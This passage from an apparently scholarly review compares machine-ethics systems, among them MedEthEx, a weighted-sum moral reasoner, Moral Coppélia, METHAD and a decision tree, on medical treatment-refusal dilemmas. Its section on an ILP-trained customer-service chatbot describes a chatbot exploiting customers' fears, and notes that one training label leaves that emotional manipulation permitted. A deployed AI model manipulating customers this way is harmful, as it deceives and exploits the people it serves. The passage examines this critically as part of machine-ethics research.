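The team argued for inductive logic programming (ILP) largely by arguing against linear weights. Other researchers have since balanced autonomy, harm and benefit with different methods, and two of them tried weights on MedEthEx's cases. Their results help show how much of MedEthEx's success came from ILP, and how much came from the small dilemma and how the team described it.

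### A weighted sum with one exception

Pontier and Hoorn (2012), in *Toward machines that behave ethically better than humans do*, describe a moral reasoner that scores each action on three duties, multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds up the results, a method the team had rejected. The weights are 1 for autonomy, 0.74 for nonmaleficence and 0.52 for beneficence. Pontier and Hoorn chose them by hand to match the order of importance they saw in the Andersons' learned principle.

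They tested the reasoner on six refusals of treatment, which are the conference paper's five training cases and the milder antibiotic case. They credit the scores to Buchanan and Brock's book, but each score is exactly half of MedEthEx's duty level. Halving every level doesn't change which action has the higher total, so the proof against linear weights still applies and at least one answer has to come out wrong. The published weights give these totals, which differ from the paper's own by a few hundredths:

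| Why the patient refuses | Accept | Try again | Experts' answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrational fear, lethal infection | -0.76 | 0.76 | Try again |
| Religious belief, lethal infection | -0.26 | 0.76 | Accept |
| Religious belief, mild complications | 0.37 | 0.13 | Accept |
| False rumours, symptoms of a virus | 0.24 | -0.24 | Accept |
| Denial of cancer | -0.13 | 0.13 | Try again |
| Resignation to a facial growth | -0.02 | 0.02 | Try again |

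The sum fails on the religious patient with the lethal infection. To correct this, Pontier and Hoorn added a rule that gives an extra 2 points to any action that satisfies autonomy to the maximum. With the rule, all six answers match.

They concede that the team was right about plain weights. They also suggest that the version without the rule may be closer to how people ordinarily think, since most laypeople might question a refusal of life-saving medicine.

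The added rule does the same job as MedEthEx's strong autonomy clause. Because autonomy has a weight of 1, adding 2 points has the same effect as raising the level for a fully autonomous refusal from 1 to 3, or from +2 to +6 on MedEthEx's scale. The same change allowed a plain weighted sum to reproduce all 18 of MedEthEx's answers.

Pontier and Hoorn's own weights reproduce only 17. When a refusal is not fully autonomous and treatment would prevent some harm but bring no other benefit, their reasoner accepts the refusal and MedEthEx challenges it. The ethicists' verdicts had left this case open, so either answer may be right. But Pontier and Hoorn took their ranking from the Andersons' principle, under which any violation of nonmaleficence is enough to challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous. To follow that principle, they needed to weight nonmaleficence above autonomy. They gave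 autonomy the highest weight because it comes first in the principle, but it comes first only for fully autonomous refusals, which the added rule already covers.

This error is good evidence that readable rules are useful. A reader can see from the harm clause that a lead of 1 on nonmaleficence is enough, but has to work through the cases to discover that a weight of 0.74 is too small.

The six matching answers are weak evidence for the reasoner, because the Andersons had learned their principle from five of the same six cases. The added rule would also have mattered more in a fuller test, because without it the sum would favor challenging a fully autonomous refusal in two untested cases of the refusal dilemma.

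A weighted sum has one clear advantage over MedEthEx's clauses. It gives each action a single number, so two actions may tie but cannot each be better than the other. Suppose a treatment would greatly improve a patient's life but also cause some harm, and his refusal is doubtful. MedEthEx's clauses recommend both actions, while the weighted sum puts accepting the refusal ahead by 0.70. However, no ethicist judged a case like this for either program, so the weighted sum's answer is not well founded.

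Pontier and Hoorn point out that a fully autonomous request for euthanasia would get the same scores as the religious patient's refusal, although many countries forbid active euthanasia. Neither method can distinguish the two cases, because the scores record that the patient will die and has chosen freely, but not whether the doctor would cause the death or allow it.

### Autonomy calculated from its parts

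In a later version of the reasoner, Pontier, Widdershoven and colleagues, in *Moral Coppélia*, replaced the single score for autonomy with a calculation. Negative autonomy is freedom from interference by others, and positive autonomy is the ability to make a considered choice. Every part gets a value from 0 to 1:

*autonomy = positive autonomy × negative autonomy*

*positive autonomy = information × cognitive functioning × reflection*

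Negative autonomy is a weighted sum of privacy, mental integrity and physical integrity.

The later reasoner multiplies the parts of positive autonomy, so a patient who has no information about his treatment scores 0, however clearly he can think. It can therefore represent a view that MedEthEx's scale excluded, that going along with a badly misinformed decision does nothing for autonomy.

Multiplication also compounds small shortfalls. A patient who scores 0.8 on information, cognitive functioning and reflection gets only 0.51 for positive autonomy, which makes him look half incapable. Taking the lowest of the three scores would give him 0.8 and would still give 0 to a patient who scored 0 on any of them. Splitting autonomy into parts gives a doctor more specific questions to answer, but someone still has to decide how to combine the answers.

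Pontier and colleagues report that the reasoner's decisions agreed with those of Dutch health judges, who sometimes allowed coercion so that a patient could make better choices later. The researchers don't give the number of cases. Judges are also a different kind of authority from ethicists, because they have to apply the law even when it conflicts with their moral views.

Their test on held-back data was on a different subject. They asked 153 participants how likely they would be to commit a crime in four scenarios, tuned the program on half of the answers, and predicted the other half fairly well. The test measures how well the program predicts what people would do, which doesn't show what they ought to do.

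### METHAD's network of principles

METHAD, a medical ethics adviser from the Technical University of Munich, covers a much wider range of dilemmas than MedEthEx. It advises on whether to carry out a treatment at all, whereas MedEthEx advises only on whether to discuss a refusal again. In one of METHAD's cases, the parents of a ten-year-old with leukaemia and a good chance of recovery want to stop chemotherapy because of its side effects. METHAD recommends continuing the chemotherapy.

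Meier, Hein and colleagues, in *METHAD*, explain that they used a fuzzy cognitive map. This is a network whose nodes stand for facts, such as the patient's ability to make decisions, or for principles, such as autonomy. The calculation has four steps:

1. The user enters facts about the patient and the treatment.
2. Each node multiplies every incoming value by the strength of its connection and adds up the results.
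3. An S-shaped curve converts this sum into a number between 0 and 1, which the node passes on.
4. The network repeats the process until the values settle, and a final node gives the recommendation. A value of 0.5 or more counts as approval of the treatment.

The S-shaped curve limits how much a benefit can count when duties conflict. On one common curve of this kind, sums of 0, 2 and 4 become 0.5, 0.88 and 0.98, so making a large benefit larger has little effect. With a strong enough connection, a competent refusal could then outweigh any benefit. A plain weighted sum has no such limit on benefits.

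A genetic algorithm set the strengths of the connections. It started with random sets of strengths, kept those that produced recommendations closest to the ethicists' answers, combined them, made some random changes and repeated the process.

The database has 69 cases, which the team took mainly from published collections of clinical cases. Where a book gave no preferred solution, the team's own ethicists supplied the answer they thought a clinical ethics committee would reach. Most of the labels therefore came from outside the project, which is an improvement on MedEthEx, but the designers still scored the details of each case.

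For testing, they held back a third of the cases, trained METHAD on the rest, and repeated this with different splits. Meier and colleagues report the following results:

| | Training cases | Held-back cases |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the ethicists | 92% | 75% |
| Average distance from the ethicists' score | 0.11 | 0.23 |

The gap between the columns suggests that METHAD partly memorised its training cases. This is not surprising, since the genetic algorithm had to set 54 connection strengths from about 46 cases at a time. The database also includes variants that differ from another case in a single detail. If a variant was used for testing and its original for training, or the reverse, the 75 percent overstates METHAD's accuracy on new cases.

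METHAD faced a harder test than MedEthEx, where the cases left for testing all belonged to one dilemma and were mostly easy to infer from the training cases. METHAD's 75 percent agreement rate on mixed clinical cases is therefore not obviously worse than MedEthEx's result.

At first METHAD did poorly on cases in which a competent patient refused very beneficial treatment, as the weighted sum had. Its scores for treating such patients against their will were 0.3 to 0.6 higher than the ethicists'. Many of its training cases combined a large benefit and few side effects with a recommendation to treat, and the algorithm had not learned that a competent refusal overrides this. The designers improved the results by adding more cases in which autonomy was decisive.

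MedEthEx learned this override only from the case of the religious patient. An if-then rule suits this part of medical ethics better than a sum does, because the right to refuse treatment is meant to hold no matter how much good the treatment would do.

METHAD is easier to inspect than most neural networks because each node has a name and a user can watch the calculation run. When a competent patient refuses treatment, the value for treating first rises because of the benefit, then falls as the refusal takes effect. But the display doesn't show which single change in the facts would have reversed the recommendation, and with 54 connections a doctor can't easily work it out.

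The project has drawn more than two dozen published commentaries. Meier and colleagues see it as a feasibility study and suggest using such a program to teach students or to give informal guidance in minor cases.

### ILP with default rules

Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019), in *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming*, kept ILP but combined it with answer set programming, a logic language in which a rule can hold by default and have exceptions. They mistakenly describe MedEthEx as choosing the action with the highest weighted sum, but its learned rule contains no weights.

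Their own example is a customer service chatbot. A trainer enters yes-or-no facts about each of the chatbot's answers and labels the answer ethical or unethical. The first four cases go as follows:

1. The chatbot calls a product a healthy way to lose weight, without supporting evidence. The trainer labels this unethical, and the learner concludes that every answer is unethical.
2. The chatbot gives an answer that has supporting evidence, and the trainer accepts it. The learner narrows the rule, so that an answer is unethical if it lacks supporting evidence.
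3. The chatbot tells a customer that she will get fat without the product. This exploits her emotions and spreads a false belief, and the trainer labels it unethical. The rule stays the same for now.
4. The chatbot exploits a customer's emotions without spreading a false belief, and the trainer accepts the answer. The learner adds a second rule, that an answer is unethical if it spreads a false belief.

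The first two steps closely resemble the start of MedEthEx's training.

Dyoub and colleagues wanted to teach the chatbot that it is wrong to manipulate customers by deliberately arousing fear or sadness. But the trainer's fourth label prevents the learner from forbidding an answer solely because it exploits their emotions. Because the rules are easy to read, a company could notice this problem and correct the label.

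However, the example does not involve balancing, because the facts don't come in degrees and nothing counts in favour of an unethical answer. The printed rules don't use exceptions either, because the trainer enters the lack of evidence as a separate fact.

Exceptions would suit MedEthEx's dilemma well. The following version is not from any of the papers, but it gives all 18 of MedEthEx's answers:

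- try again if treatment would prevent any harm, unless the refusal is fully autonomous;
- try again if treatment would significantly improve the patient's life, unless the refusal is fully autonomous;
- accept the refusal unless there is a reason to try again.

These rules always recommend exactly one action, because they have the doctor accept the refusal whenever she has no reason to try again. They therefore avoid both the gaps in MedEthEx's conference version and the contradictions in its journal version. However, missing information can change what they recommend. "Unless" here means "unless the program can show", so if the doctor doesn't know whether the refusal is fully autonomous, the program proceeds as if it were not. MedEthEx prompts her for more information in that situation, which is safer.

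The work is still at an early stage. Dyoub and colleagues ran a learner on a small set of examples, report no accuracy figure, and leave a test with real conversations for later. Lisi's *Towards an ILP Application in Machine Ethics* (2020) also illustrates the approach with examples from preliminary tests. *Care Robots Learning Rules of Ethical Behavior*, by Dyoub, Costantini and Letteri, is closer to the Andersons' work on elder care because it applies rule learning, supervised by a human teacher, to robots that care for older people.

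### A decision tree on the same cases

None of these systems shows whether MedEthEx needed ILP, because each changed the cases, the scoring or the source of the answers as well as the method. A direct comparison is simple enough to do by hand. At each step, a decision tree chooses the question that best separates the verdicts. Take the five training cases from the conference paper:

1. The tree first asks whether the refusal is fully autonomous. This isolates the religious patient, whose refusal the doctor should accept. Every other useful question would leave both groups with mixed verdicts.
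2. For the other four patients, it can ask whether treatment would prevent any harm. The frightened patient and the cancer patient answer yes, and the doctor should try again with both.
3. The patient with the virus and the man with the facial growth remain. The tree separates them by asking whether the benefit would be significant.

The finished tree gives the same answers as MedEthEx in all 18 cases. It needs no more examples than the conference version of MedEthEx did, and a doctor can read it just as easily.

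The tree is less reliable with the journal version's four cases, which leave out the frightened patient. In those cases, asking whether the harm would be severe isolates the religious patient as well as asking about autonomy does. A tree that used the severity question would accept every refusal that risks severe harm, including one based on an irrational fear. This error cannot occur in MedEthEx, because its clauses set only minimums.

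This protection comes from the form of the conditions the team gave the learner. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* attributes ILP's ability to learn from few examples to such background knowledge. ILP makes it convenient to build in these assumptions, but other methods can use them too. For example, one could forbid a decision tree to treat greater harm as a reason to accept.

### Which advantages of ILP hold up

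The table compares the systems, using the journal version of MedEthEx:

| System | How it encodes duties | Source of the judgments | Cases | What the builders measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedEthEx | Whole-number levels and four learned clauses | One book and the project's ethicist | 4 for training, 18 possible | Agreement with the team's own answers | All 14 remaining cases |
| Weighted-sum reasoner | Levels from -1 to 1, weights set by hand and one added rule | The same expert answers | 6 | Agreement with those answers | 6 of 6, or 5 without the added rule |
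| Moral Coppélia | As above, with autonomy calculated from six parts | Dutch health judges | Not stated | Agreement with court decisions | Agreement, without a figure |
| METHAD | Named nodes with 54 learned connection strengths | Casebooks and the team's ethicists | 69 | Agreement on held-back cases | 75% |
| Chatbot with ILP | Yes-or-no facts and learned rules | A trainer | 6 worked examples | No accuracy figure | Short, readable rules |

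The claim that ILP needs few examples has the least support. MedEthEx used four cases and METHAD used 69, but METHAD had to cover children, patients who had lost the ability to decide and many kinds of treatment. The weighted-sum reasoner used no training cases, since its designers took their ranking from a finished rule. For the refusal dilemma, an ordinary decision tree trained on five cases does as well.

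Checkable consistency is a real but limited advantage. Checking can reveal contradictions in MedEthEx's clauses, but a weighted sum has no such contradictions to find. METHAD would be much harder to check in full. If each of its 20 inputs had four possible values, there would be about 1.1 trillion combinations. But that is largely because it has more inputs, and 18 cases can be checked by hand whatever the method.

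Readability is the best-supported advantage of these rules. Short rules revealed that the chatbot's training permitted emotional manipulation and that Pontier and Hoorn's weights depart from the principle behind them. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* also describes an experiment on whether such rules help people. Participants could not work out a concept from the data on their own but applied it correctly when given the definition an ILP system had learned. A similar trial could give some doctors MedEthEx's training cases and others its rule, then compare their judgments of new patients. The 2006 papers on MedEthEx report no such trial.

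The same paper proposes that programs may generate ethical rules as long as ethicists approve them by consensus. This goes further than MedEthEx, because the ethicists would judge the rules as well as the cases behind them. They could reasonably vote on four clauses or a small decision tree, but hardly on 54 connection strengths.
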